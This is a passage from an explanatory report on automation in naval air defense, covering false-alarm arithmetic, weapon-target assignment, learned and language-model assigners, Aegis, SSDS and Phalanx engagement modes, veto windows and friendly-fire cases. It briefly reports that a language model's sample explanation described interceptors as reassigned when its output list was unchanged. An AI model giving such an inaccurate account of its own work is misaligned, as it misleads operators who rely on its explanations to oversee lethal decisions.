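P(hostile | alarm) = ph / (ph + f(1 − p))

where p is the share of tracks that are hostile, h is the share of hostile tracks that the classifier catches, and f is the share of other tracks that it wrongly flags. With p = 0.00001, h = 0.99 and f = 0.001, the answer is 0.0098.

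A ship that detects 1,000 new tracks a day would get about one false alarm a day and detect a real attacker about once every 100 days. An alarm raises the chance that a track is hostile from one in 100,000 to about one in 100, which is enough to justify calling the aircraft on the radio but far from enough to justify firing at it.

The same classifier becomes far more trustworthy as attacks become more common.

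| Share of tracks that are hostile | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 99% |

In a declared war, airliners mostly stay away, and a larger share of the remaining tracks may be hostile. But a crew could also be in a busy shipping region where fighting has just begun and airliners are still flying. The crew cannot work out which row of the table applies from the software's accuracy figures, so someone has to judge how likely an attack is and update that judgment as conditions change.

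A second test can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. If it had the same error rates, a track that failed both tests would have about a 91% chance of being hostile. Two tests that both count a missing encrypted IFF reply against an aircraft would help much less, because they would tend to flag the same airliners.

### What the crew decides by writing the rules

When a crew writes doctrine statements, it decides in advance what evidence counts as suspicious, where an aircraft may fly without attracting attention, and which rule takes precedence when two conflict. The crew also decides, if only implicitly, how many false alarms it will accept to avoid missing an attack. A strict rule may suit a declared war, when few airliners are flying, but produce many false alarms if it stays in place after a ceasefire.

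If an officer worried about a fast attack lowers a speed criterion from 500 knots to 450, an airliner cruising at 486 knots will meet that part of the rule for a hostile aircraft. The operator on watch that night may see only the resulting symbol and may not know that the officer changed the rule in the afternoon.

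## How software assigns weapons to threats

A ranked list shows a crew which threat is most urgent, but not how many missiles to fire at each one or which ship should fire them. According to Laird's (2016) Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Heterogeneous Defensive Naval Weapon Assignment to Swarming Threats in Real-Time*, the systems on American ships at the time generally recommended the first available response to the threat with the least time to impact, and a ship's separate weapon systems did not communicate with one another. This approach can work against one or two missiles, but in a large raid, the best response to the first threat may use up an interceptor that the crew needs for the fifth.

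### The assignment formula

Since the 1950s, operations researchers have tried to calculate the whole plan at once. They call this the weapon-target assignment problem, and its usual form is

minimize Σⱼ Vⱼ Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^(xᵢⱼ)

subject to Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ mᵢ for every weapon type i

- Vⱼ is the value of whatever threat j will destroy if it gets through.
- pᵢⱼ is the chance that one interceptor of type i stops threat j.
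- xᵢⱼ is the number of interceptors of type i that the force fires at threat j. This is what the software has to choose.
- mᵢ is the number of interceptors of type i available.

The symbol Σ means "add up" and Π means "multiply together". If interceptors succeed or fail independently, the product is the chance that they all miss. Multiplying that chance by the value at stake gives the expected loss from one threat, and adding up these losses gives the expected loss from the whole raid.

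Suppose one missile is heading for a ship valued at 10 and another for a ship valued at 4. The force has three interceptors, and each has a 70% chance of stopping the missile it is fired at.

| Fired at the first missile | Fired at the second | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 10 × 0.027 + 4 = 4.27 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 × 0.09 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.10 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.09 = 3.36 |
| 0 | 3 | 10 + 4 × 0.027 = 10.11 |

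The best plan is to fire twice at the first missile and once at the second. Even so, both ships survive only about 64% of the time (0.91 × 0.7).

The answer also depends on how well the interceptors work, which nobody knows exactly before a battle. If each one succeeded only 30% of the time, the best plan would be to fire all three at the first missile.

### What each ship is worth

If the second ship is worth 0.5 instead of 4, and the interceptors again succeed 70% of the time, firing two at the first missile and one at the second gives an expected loss of 1.05. Firing all three at the first missile gives 0.77, so the best plan leaves the second ship undefended. The third interceptor raises the first ship's chance of survival from 91% to about 97%, whereas firing it at the second missile would raise the second ship's chance from zero to 70%.

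The plan changes when the second ship's value falls below 0.9. A staff officer who lowers it from 1 to 0.8 while preparing for a deployment may see this as a small correction, but the change determines whether that ship's crew is defended in this situation. If values followed crew size, a carrier with 5,000 people aboard would be worth 25 times as much as a frigate with 200, and the frigate would get no interceptor, even if nobody intended that outcome.

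A navy could add a rule that every threatened ship gets at least one interceptor if there are enough. In this example, the rule would raise the expected loss from 0.77 to 1.05. Planners might well accept the higher loss, but they have to think of the rule before the attack.

There is little public information about who sets such values for ships. Lee and colleagues write that in the defense of a whole region, this is the job of the joint task force commander, who lists the assets to defend, such as cities, airports and seaports, and can reorder the list as the campaign changes.

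A list like that is at least easy to inspect. Priorities are harder to notice inside a scoring formula. Laird's program, Athena, recommends which of a ship's weapons to use against each threat. Someone first gives the threat a level from 0 to 3 according to the damage it could do, and the program calculates

priority = 10 × level³ × chance of hitting the ship

A level 3 threat with a 50% chance of hitting scores 135, and a level 2 threat that is certain to hit scores 80. If the formula used the level itself instead of its cube, the scores would be 15 and 20, and the level 2 threat would rank higher. An operator who sees only the recommendation cannot know that it depends on this choice.

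### Why large raids are hard to calculate

The example had four sensible plans, but the number of possible plans grows very quickly as interceptors and threats are added. If each of 10 different interceptors can go to any of 10 threats, there are 10 billion plans. With 20 of each there are about 10²⁶, and a computer checking a billion a second would need more than three billion years to check them all.

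Assigning weapons to threats is an NP-complete problem, so no known method is guaranteed to find the best plan quickly in every large case. Exact methods can still solve some large cases quickly because they rule out whole groups of plans without checking each one. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 method by Bertsimas and Paskov that solves large problems in seconds. But a crew with five seconds to respond needs to know that an answer will arrive in time, so many systems are designed to find a good plan instead of the best one.

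A common shortcut is to assign one interceptor at a time, always where it prevents the most expected loss. In the original example, with ships worth 10 and 4, it works like this:

| Interceptor | Loss it prevents at the first missile | Loss it prevents at the second | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.0 | 2.8 | First missile |
| Second | 2.1 | 2.8 | Second missile |
| Third | 2.1 | 0.84 | First missile |

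This shortcut finds the best plan because the interceptors are identical, but it can fail when they differ. Suppose destroyers A and B have one interceptor each. A can reach both missiles and succeeds 80% of the time, while B can reach only the first and succeeds 70% of the time. The shortcut assigns A to the first missile, since that prevents the most loss. B can then only fire at the same missile, and the expected loss is 4.6. Assigning A to the second missile and B to the first would reduce the expected loss to 3.8.

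Another way to save time is to simplify the problem. Athena took about three seconds on an ordinary laptop to plan a defense against 13 threats with four weapon systems, considering 312 possible pairings over three time periods. It found the best plan according to its own scores, but it allowed only one weapon per threat and assumed that every shot would succeed. Laird expected the program to run repeatedly, so that it would assign another weapon to any threat still on the screen.

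### Firing once, or firing and looking

In a single salvo, a ship fires all the interceptors it intends to use before learning whether any have hit. Hong (2026) proves in *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats* that if the interceptors are identical and so are the threats, spreading the interceptors as evenly as possible minimizes the expected number of threats that get through. This is because each extra interceptor aimed at the same threat lowers that number by less than the one before. If one threat has three interceptors and another has one, moving one from the first to the second always reduces the expected number.

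Hong compares spreading interceptors evenly across threats with choosing each target at random, which is roughly what might happen if ships fired without coordinating. If there are 10 threats and 21 interceptors, each with an 80% chance of success, an average of 0.37 threats get through when the interceptors are spread evenly and 1.74 when targets are random.

In shoot-look-shoot firing, the crew fires, checks which threats have survived, and fires again only at those. Suppose two equally valuable ships each face one missile, and the force has four interceptors that each have a 70% chance of hitting. Firing two at each missile in one salvo lets through 0.18 missiles on average. If the force instead fires one at each missile and then divides the other two among the survivors, the average falls to about 0.09. It also uses about three interceptors on average instead of four, because both first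 shots hit about half the time.

It is hard to find time to check whether the first shot worked. Suppose a ship's interceptor flies at 680 m/s and the crew needs five seconds after the first intercept to assess the result and fire again.

| | Attacker at 300 m/s | Attacker at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's distance at the first launch | 20 km | 20 km |
| Distance at the first intercept | 13.9 km | 8.6 km |
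| Distance at the second launch | 12.4 km | 4.1 km |
| Distance at the second intercept | 8.6 km | 1.8 km |

The slower attacker leaves time for a second shot. Against the faster one, the second intercept is so close that debris might hit the ship, and any delay would make that intercept impossible. The crew may do better to fire both interceptors at the start, even though one will often be wasted.

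Chen and colleagues, at the Naval Postgraduate School and the University of California, Berkeley, studied how to divide fire over several rounds. In their July 2026 paper, the defender has a fixed number of shots in each round and learns only at the end of the round which threats have survived. Some threats are harder to hit than others. The researchers considered three aims: clearing all the threats as quickly as possible, maximizing the chance of clearing them by a deadline, and minimizing shots wasted on threats already destroyed.

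The researchers proved that spreading fire evenly among the surviving threats is the best policy for all three aims if the threats are equally hard to hit, or if the defender has at most two shots per round. They also calculated the best policy for raids of two to seven threats, with one to three shots per threat in each round. Spreading fire evenly came within 15% of the best policy on average for every aim. Shortcuts that accounted for how hard each threat was to hit came within about 1% when matched to the right aim.

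Spreading shots evenly works worst when some threats are much harder to stop than others. Suppose a ship has four shots and one round to stop two missiles, and a shot succeeds 90% of the time against the first but only 20% against the second. Firing two at each gives a 36% chance of stopping both, while firing one at the easy missile and three at the hard one gives 44%. With more rounds, it can make sense to ignore an easy threat at first. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the defender has three rounds of three shots, and single shots at the three threats fail 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. The best opening is two shots at the hardest, one at the next and none at the easiest, which the defender can almost certainly destroy later. This relies on all three threats having the same deadline, since waiting could be fatal if the easiest would arrive first.

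Even spreading is easy for a crew to oversee. They can see at a glance whether every surviving threat has about the same number of interceptors, without knowing how the software estimated each threat's difficulty. But the rule ignores what each threat is aimed at. With three interceptors and two missiles, it doesn't specify which missile gets the extra interceptor, yet in the original example the expected losses are 2.10 if the first missile gets it and 3.36 if the second does.

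### Assigning weapons across a force

The prototype that the US Navy tried aboard the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, which ranked threats to the whole force, also recommended which ship should fire at each one and when. Lee and colleagues call its method "pi-leveling", short for probability of intercept leveling. It took account of every engagement already under way and of five other things:

- how likely the force wanted each kill to be
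- the earliest time at which each ship could intercept
- the positions and movements of the firing ship and the target
- what each weapon could do
- how busy each firing ship already was

The last of these helps prevent the nearest cruiser from receiving every task while a destroyer farther away has missiles to spare. Lee and colleagues don't give the formula. Judging by its name, the method evened out the chance of interception across attackers, so that the force did not defend heavily against some and barely at all against others.

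The kill probability a commander requires greatly affects how long the missiles last. If each interceptor has a 70% chance of success, raising the requirement from 90% to 99% increases the missiles needed per threat from two to four. A force with 24 interceptors can then engage six attackers instead of 12.

The battle group commander and staff used the prototype during a six-month deployment off the Korean peninsula, and the Navy then asked for more. This suggests that officers found it useful. Lee and colleagues do not report measuring whether its assignments were better than those the staff would have made without it.

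A program that plans for the whole force needs information from every ship, and the plan may be lost if the ship running it is hit or jammed. Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Marginal Return*, propose a method without a central planner. The researchers are at Adelaide University and Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. Applied to ships, it would work roughly as follows:

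1. Each ship calculates how much its own weapons would reduce the expected loss at each threat it can reach, and bids accordingly.
2. The ships pass their bids to their neighbors, which relay them.
3. If two bids conflict, the ships agree on which to accept. They can accept bids that do not conflict at the same time, because the reductions in loss simply add up.
4. The ships bid again, taking the accepted assignments into account.

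No ship needs information about the weapons the others carry. The method also keeps messages to a minimum, which suits a force trying to stay hidden. In simulations, it produced better assignments with less communication than the earlier methods the researchers tested.

Their formula also adds a penalty for each weapon used, so the software holds a weapon back when firing it would reduce the expected loss by less than the penalty. In the original example, a fourth interceptor would reduce the expected loss by at most 0.84. If the penalty is 1, the software keeps that interceptor for a later raid. Whoever sets the penalty therefore decides how much extra risk the ships should take in the current raid to save ammunition for later ones.

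This is a form of self-synchronization in which computers do the coordinating. It could prevent two destroyers from each leaving a drone to the other, if their messages get through. However, a force commander who wants to veto a pairing may not see it until the ships' computers have settled on it, when there may be little time left.

### Learned policies and language models

Two studies from 2025 replaced the usual calculation with AI. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) trained a neural network by trial and error in a simulator. Four fixed weapons defended an area on land against fifty drones. The area contained three zones, valued at 2, 5 and 10. Whenever a drone hit a zone, the network received a penalty equal to the drone's explosive power times the zone's value. After 80 million training steps, Palmas tested the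 network in 500 simulated attacks. Average damage was 40.7% of the maximum possible, compared with 52.1% for a rule Palmas wrote by hand.

The rule was a weak baseline, at least as printed in the paper. It scores a drone by dividing the distance to each zone by that zone's value and radius, then adding the results. Lower scores mean greater urgency. This gives the most weight to distance from the least valuable zone. A drone arriving at the zone worth 2 scores about 0.9, while an identical drone arriving at the zone worth 10 scores about 2.9 and so ranks as less urgent. The results show that the network learned a useful policy, but not that it would beat a well-designed rule or an optimization method.

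In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025) of the German Aerospace Center used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, to assign interceptors to targets in a simulation. Ten interceptors defended three sites against ten targets that did not maneuver. Every few moments, a program sent the model a text description of the situation, including distances, closing speeds, threat levels and each site's priority. The model returned a list matching interceptors to targets. If the list was unusable, the program queried the model again, and after repeated failures it switched to a conventional algorithm.

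The interceptors stopped all ten targets, but conventional algorithms did about as well in the same scenario, so the result is weak evidence that the language model helped. The model also started from either a random assignment or one produced by a conventional algorithm, and its instructions were to keep that assignment unless a change was clearly better. Each answer took one to two seconds, during which a missile at 900 m/s would fly up to 1.8 km.

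Autenrieb and Ostermann hope that such models will make assignments easier to understand, since they can provide explanations in words. But in their own sample reply, the explanation describes two interceptors as reassigned, while the list above it is identical to the previous assignment. The sample is only an illustration, but an operator who read just the explanation would believe that the plan had changed.

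### Decoys, duplicate tracks and airliners

These methods all start from a list of threats, and the simulations treat everything on the list as a real attacker. In Palmas's simulation, the sensors misjudged drones' positions and recognized a medium-sized explosive charge only 40% of the time, but every contact was still hostile. Palmas left decoys for future work. Chen and colleagues assume that the defender learns correctly which threats have survived each round. In a real battle, a crew that mistook a damaged missile for a destroyed one might not fire at it again.

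In the original example, errors in the threat list can raise the expected loss. Suppose the enemy adds a decoy that looks like a second missile heading for the more valuable ship. The software now lists three threats and fires one interceptor at each. The expected loss from the two real missiles doubles, from 2.10 to 4.20. If a duplicate track instead makes the missile heading for the less valuable ship appear twice, the software fires two of the three interceptors at that missile, and the expected loss is 3.36.

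According to Lee and colleagues, studies from the 1970s found that coordinating a battle group's weapons would make the group much more effective, but these studies assumed perfect tracking, perfect alignment between ships and adequate data links. The fleet had none of these, and friendly units still engaged each other many times in its exercises.

Mistaken identity is a more basic problem, because the standard formula counts only the harm from failing to stop a threat. It includes no harm from shooting down an airliner. To add it, let h be the chance that a track is hostile, V the loss if an attacker gets through, and W the harm done by destroying an innocent aircraft. An interceptor that succeeds with probability p prevents an expected loss of phV and causes an expected harm of p(1 − h)W. Firing reduces the total only if

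h > W / (V + W)

If losing the ship and shooting down an airliner are equally bad, firing makes sense only when the track is more likely than not to be hostile. If shooting down an airliner is nine times as bad, the chance that the track is hostile must be above 90%. A better interceptor does not change the threshold, because p cancels out. For the earlier classifier, whose alarms were right only 1% of the time, firing on an alarm alone would make sense only if losing the ship were more than 99 times as bad as shooting down an airliner.

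The calculation leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence, which is often the best choice when there is time. It also requires someone to assign values to h and W. None of the simulations described here includes h or W, so their results apply only after someone has correctly identified every track on the list as an enemy.

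## Engagement modes and the operator's remaining role

Software can identify a track, rank it and choose a weapon within seconds, but it can fire only if the crew has allowed it to. On an American warship, the crew chooses a mode, writes rules about which tracks the software may engage, and sets a switch that permits or blocks launches. These choices determine whether an operator must approve each shot or step in to prevent one.

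### The four Aegis modes

Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, who commanded an Aegis destroyer and later ran the Aegis missile defense program, briefly described the Aegis system's modes in CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue*.

| Mode | What the software does | Who launches |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Leaves the engagement to the crew | A person |
| Semi-auto | Suggests an action | A person |
| Auto | Prepares the whole engagement, and in some cases launches | A person or the software, as the crew has set it |
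| Auto-special | Carries out the whole engagement | The software |

An outsider who knows that a ship is in auto still can't tell whether a human is in the loop or on it, because the crew can decide separately whether a person takes the last step. Druggan said crews use auto-special only in certain situations, which he did not list.

The crew can also set how much the software does before launch. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for combat system manuals, requires writers to cover manual, semiautomatic and automatic ways of pairing threats with weapons. A captain could therefore let the computer choose the missile and still insist that a person fire it.

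*Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a Naval War College paper by a Navy commander, describes this as close to normal American practice. Aegis can launch without approval, but the Navy deliberately requires a human decision first. Operators told Montgomery that this decision belongs to the commanding officer. They also didn't trust the system to fire by itself, partly because radars sometimes show contacts that don't exist and miss real ones.

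Druggan, by contrast, said crews were comfortable with automation and used it daily. He was speaking as head of an Aegis program, while Montgomery cites only one interview on trust, with a former air defense instructor. Both could be right, since a sailor may be comfortable letting software label tracks and still not want it to launch a missile.

### A rule that can fire a missile

Crews write doctrine statements for firing as well as for identification. In the automatic modes, the firing statements specify which tracks the software may engage. According to Montgomery, crews write the statements before a deployment, using intelligence about likely threats, and should update them when the ship moves to another region.

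Suppose a crew wants protection from sea-skimming missiles and writes this rule:

*If an air track is labeled "unknown assumed enemy" or "hostile", is below 300 m, is faster than 200 m/s, and will pass within 2 km of the ship, engage it automatically.*

A missile flying at 5 m and 300 m/s meets every condition. An airliner cruising at 10,000 m doesn't, even if the software has mislabeled it. But a friendly fighter with a broken transponder, returning to the carrier at 150 m and 250 m/s, might meet them all, because it meets the height and speed conditions and may pass close to the ship. A separate identification rule may already have labeled it "unknown assumed enemy" because it gave no encrypted IFF reply.

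The identification rule supplies the label, and the firing rule acts on it. The officer who wrote the identification rule may have meant only to draw attention to such aircraft. Montgomery found that poor understanding of how doctrine statements interact was one reason for operators' distrust. The crew could exclude the carrier's return route from the firing rule, but an enemy missile could then approach along that route without triggering the rule.

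Engineers ashore also change what the system will do. Eckstein (2024) reported in *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* that the Navy and Lockheed Martin had fielded new software for destroyers fighting in the Red Sea. Such an update can help a crew against the next attack, but the crew has to learn how its existing rules work with the new software.

### How a crew stops Aegis

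A sailor uses a key to turn the Fire Inhibit Switch, which enables or disables the ship's vertical missile launchers. When the switch is in the non-firing position, Aegis cannot launch from them, whatever the mode or the doctrine statements.

The switch reliably prevents unwanted launches, but it also blocks wanted ones, so a crew that leaves it in the non-firing position must turn it before defending the ship. If the crew leaves it in the firing position and selects an automatic mode, they have to notice any mistake before the missile leaves, because the switch has no effect after launch. If the missile homes on reflected radar energy, the crew might still make it miss by turning off the illuminator, but only if someone recognizes the mistake during the flight.

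### The Ship Self-Defense System

The US Navy's carriers and many of its amphibious ships use another system, the Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS), for short-range defense. In one setting, it only recommends when to engage. In automatic mode, it can fire missiles, jam an attacker's radar or launch decoys. The carrier version, Mk 2, makes its engagement decisions "via doctrine", according to *SSDS Mk 2 Combat System Integration* (Thomas, Bailey and colleagues, 2001). Mk 2 can also request an IFF challenge without waiting for an operator.

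The designers required false engagements, in which the system fires at something that isn't there, to be "many, many years" apart, even though the system had to react to a real missile almost immediately. An ordinary tracking system might wait for four detections in seven radar sweeps before showing a track. SSDS can accept one to three detections if the radar also measures that the object is closing fast, because clutter rarely produces such measurements.

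The software then checks the track's quality before firing automatically. It starts with the score

q = log₁₀(1/E)

where E is the number of false tracks expected per hour under the current conditions. A score of 3 corresponds to one false track every 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. A score of 5 corresponds to one every 11 years.

If the score is too low, the software waits for another detection. It calculates the chance that random clutter would happen to fall where the next detection should be:

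P = 1 − (1 − A/G)ᴺ

A is the area where the software expects the detection, G is the area of the whole defended region, and N is the number of detections in that region per sweep. If A is a thousandth of G, P is about 2% with 20 detections per sweep and about 18% with 200.

In quiet conditions, a track that starts with a score of 3 needs one more detection to meet a standard of one false track in roughly six years, because only 2% of false tracks would pass that test. In heavy clutter, it needs three more detections to meet the same standard. If the radar sweeps every four seconds, the clutter adds eight seconds to the wait.

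This test measures only whether the object is real. A large airliner that the radar has tracked for ten minutes would get an excellent score. Whether SSDS fires at it then depends on the doctrine statements and on the identity the crew or software has assigned it.

SSDS Mk 2 also relies heavily on tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability, so a carrier may fire automatically at a track that depends on another ship's radar.

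### The Phalanx gun

Phalanx is a 20 mm gun with its own radars and computer, and it is usually a ship's last chance to shoot down a missile. Ziezulewicz gives its maximum rate of fire as 4,500 rounds a minute. The US Navy's engineering command, NAVSEA, says such weapons are designed to respond automatically, faster than people can react.

The US Navy's *Fire Controlman, Volume 2* (2000), a training manual, describes two main modes for Phalanx. In automatic mode, the system searches for a target, evaluates whether the target is a threat, fires, and assesses whether the target has been destroyed. In manual mode, it does the same up to the point of firing, then displays a recommendation, and an operator fires. Operators use a panel in the combat information center or one near the gun, and can override the gun to break off an engagement.

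"Manual" means something different on Phalanx than on Aegis. Phalanx's manual mode is closer to Aegis's semi-auto mode, because the operator receives a target that the system has already classified as a threat. A captain who orders every system into manual may therefore leave the Aegis operator with much more to decide than the Phalanx operator.

The operator's work changes with the setting:

| Setting | Before an attack | During it | Afterwards |
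|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis manual | Checks identities and the air picture | Chooses the target and weapon, and fires | Decides whether to fire again |
| Aegis semi-auto | Also checks the rules behind the suggestions | Accepts or rejects each suggestion | Decides whether to act on the next suggestion |
| Aegis auto or auto-special, with software launching | Writes the firing rules and enables the launchers | Watches for mistakes and stops unwanted shots | Checks what the ship hit, disables the launchers if the danger has passed, and revises the rules |
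| SSDS recommending | Enters doctrine and checks sensors | Decides whether to follow each recommendation | Checks the result and considers another shot |
| SSDS automatic | Also decides which weapons and decoys may act | Supervises several defenses at once | Checks the result and returns to a lower setting |
| Phalanx manual | Keeps the gun ready | Fires when the gun recommends it | Watches for another recommendation |
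| Phalanx automatic | Checks that friendly ships and aircraft are clear | Overrides the gun if it picks a wrong target | Takes the gun out of automatic mode |

### Levels of automation

Engineers compare arrangements like these using a standard scale introduced in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a 1978 MIT report by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) developed the scale further. The naval examples below are approximate.

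| Level | What the computer does | Nearest naval example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | A hand-drawn plot |
| 2 | Offers all the options | |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | |
| 4 | Suggests one | Aegis semi-auto, SSDS recommending |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | Phalanx manual, Aegis auto with a person launching |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Aegis or SSDS firing automatically, with time to stop it |
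| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Phalanx automatic, or Aegis and SSDS when there is no time to stop them |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | |

Whether a system operates at level 6 or level 7 depends on the incoming threat as well as the settings. On the same ship, in the same mode and under the same rules, an operator may have time to veto a shot at a slow drone but not one at a supersonic missile.

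A single level of automation also can't describe a whole engagement, so the 2000 paper divides automation into four types, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. On an Aegis ship in manual mode, only the choice of action is near the bottom of the scale. Computers still form the tracks, may label them under identification rules, and steer the missile after launch.

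### The veto window

The veto window is the time in which a person can still stop an automatic shot. Its greatest possible length is

w = (D − d)/v − f − d/u

Suppose a ship's radar first detects a sea-skimming missile at the radar horizon, D = 28 km away, and the closest acceptable intercept is d = 5 km from the ship. The missile flies at speed v, and the interceptor's average speed is u = 680 m/s. Forming a track takes f = 10 seconds, long enough for a radar that sweeps every five seconds to detect the missile three times.

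| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From detection to the 5 km point | 76.7 s | 25.6 s |
| Forming a track | 10 s | 10 s |
| Interceptor's flight | 7.4 s | 7.4 s |
| **Longest possible veto window** | **About 59 s** | **About 8 s** |

An operator has eight seconds to notice the alert, find the track, judge it and press a button. An operator who is already watching that track might do this in time.

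These are upper limits because they assume that the software waits until the last moment to fire. Software that fires as soon as it has a track leaves no veto window, even against the slower missile. But waiting may use up time for further attempts. If the crew or the software needs five seconds after each intercept to assess the result and fire again, the slower missile leaves these choices:

| Wait before the first launch | Attempts possible | Chance of stopping the missile, if each attempt works 70% of the time |
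|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 s | 3 | 97% |
| 16 to 41 s | 2 | 91% |
| 42 to 59 s | 1 | 70% |

In this example, a 15-second veto window doesn't reduce the ship's chance of stopping the missile, because the ship gets three attempts with or without it. Giving the operator another 15 seconds raises the chance that the missile gets through from about 3% to 9%. Against the faster missile, the ship has time for only one attempt even if it fires at once. Waiting eight seconds still allows that attempt, but leaves no margin for a late detection or a slow launch.

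Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Five seconds would fit within both windows but would take up more than half of the shorter one. The group would exempt time-critical defensive systems, which could well include the shipboard weapons with the shortest windows.

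Montgomery draws the opposite lesson from short windows. She opens with a fictional attack in the South China Sea on the destroyer USS Nitze, whose crew has set Aegis to require human permission. Missiles flying at three times the speed of sound hit the ship before its defenses can stop them. At that speed, the formula gives a veto window of about five seconds, so her concern about delay is well founded. She also argues that keeping a person in the loop is a poor remedy for an unreliable system, but her evidence also counts against removing that person. If operators distrust Aegis because it sometimes tracks things that don't exist, removing the operator would let the ship respond faster without correcting those tracks.

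### Decisions that move to the afternoon

When the veto window is eight seconds, the crew exercises most of its judgment while writing the firing rules. At that stage, an officer can look up airways, ask when friendly aircraft will return, and check a rule against the day's recorded traffic to see which tracks it would have engaged.

The captain also has to choose a mode without knowing whether an attack will come. Automatic firing protects the ship from a fast missile but increases the danger to friendly aircraft, while requiring approval does the reverse. The better choice may change within hours, such as when a ship leaves a quiet area or a ceasefire begins, so someone has to remember to change the setting. Druggan told CSIS that the captain remains accountable for every weapon that leaves the ship, whichever mode is in use.

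The supervisor on watch has a narrower job than an operator who approves each shot, but not an easy one. Like a force commander with a veto, the supervisor has only enough time in eight seconds to recognize a familiar problem, such as a radar that has been showing false contacts all evening. The supervisor therefore needs to keep track of events the rules don't cover, even during hours when the automation works perfectly.

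### USS Jarrett and USS Gravely

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri was shelling Iraqi forces with the frigate USS Jarrett nearby. Missouri launched chaff, clouds of reflective material that confuse a missile's radar. Jarrett's Phalanx was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. The US Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* reports that about four rounds hit Missouri. One went through a berth, but nobody was hurt.

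Sources disagree about how this happened. In the official account, a malfunction caused the burst during an Iraqi missile attack, in which the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot the missile down. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places the burst that afternoon, after Gloucester had left. In this version, another British ship saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and warned of a missile. Missouri launched chaff, which fell between the two American ships. Jarrett's gun was already set to engage automatically and fired at the chaff.

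The War Zone's sequence is more convincing because it separates the two alarms and explains why Missouri used chaff each time. The official account comes from investigators studying exposure to depleted uranium, who had less reason to establish exactly when the gun fired. If the later time is correct, there was no missile. In that case, people on one ship misread smoke, people on another launched chaff, and a gun on a third fired at the chaff under a setting chosen earlier. An operator could have overridden the gun but would have had to be very quick, as Phalanx's current maximum rate is 75 rounds per second.

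Leaving the Phalanx gun out of automatic mode has dangers too. In 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two Exocet missiles and killed 37 sailors. According to a U.S. Naval Institute account, the crew put Phalanx into "standby mode" at about the time the pilot fired his second missile. The gun could not fire by itself in standby, though automatic mode might not have saved the ship.

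USS Gravely fared better on January 30, 2024, when a Houthi cruise missile came within a nautical mile of the ship. CENTCOM (2024), the American command for the Middle East, reported no injuries or damage but didn't name the weapon that stopped the missile. A senior defense official confirmed to Ziezulewicz that it was Phalanx.

Officials have not disclosed which mode the gun was in. A captain might want automatic fire when there is so little time to respond. With the missile about six seconds away, an operator in manual mode would have needed to be at the panel and ready to fire almost as soon as the recommendation appeared.

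American destroyers had previously stopped such missiles at eight miles or more, according to CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*. *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) gives their likely speed as around 1,100 km/h, or 306 m/s. At that speed, this missile would have taken about 37 seconds to get from eight miles away to within a mile of the ship. The defense official declined to explain why none of Gravely's longer-range weapons had stopped it.

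## Experiments and field studies of crews using automated aids

Navies seldom disclose how crews used automation in real engagements, so most evidence comes from simulators. Much of it dates from Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a US Navy research program that began after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988. Over about nine years, its researchers tested a clearer display and better team training as ways to help crews.

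### What experienced officers got wrong

*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that captains and tactical action officers decide mostly by recognition. When officers assessed a situation, 87% of their information exchanges involved matching events to something they had seen before. In another 12%, they worked out a story to explain events that fitted no familiar pattern.

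Recognition is fast, but it fails when an officer starts from the wrong facts. In tests with the Navy's existing displays, experienced officers confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and attributed one track's actions to another. Some kept their first judgment of a track for the whole scenario despite new information, as Liebhaber and Feher also found among Aegis sailors.

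### A display that leaves the decision to the officers

The program's designers chose not to automate the decision. Their prototype presented data the ship already had in a form that was easier to remember and compare.

| Part of the display | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Track summary | The selected track's current speed, height and other sensor data |
| Track profile | Its past heights and distances, with the ranges of its weapons and the ship's |
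| Response manager | The planned responses, and when to carry out each one |
| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against the current judgment, and the assumptions behind it |
| Comparison to norms | How closely the track fitted the pattern of a known threat |
| Priority and alert lists | The most urgent tracks and recent warnings |

Suppose the officers suspect that an aircraft is about to attack. The basis for assessment might list its course towards the ship as evidence for this, its position in an airway as evidence against, and its carrying a weapon as an assumption. The officers could then ask a friendly pilot to fly past and check whether it is armed.

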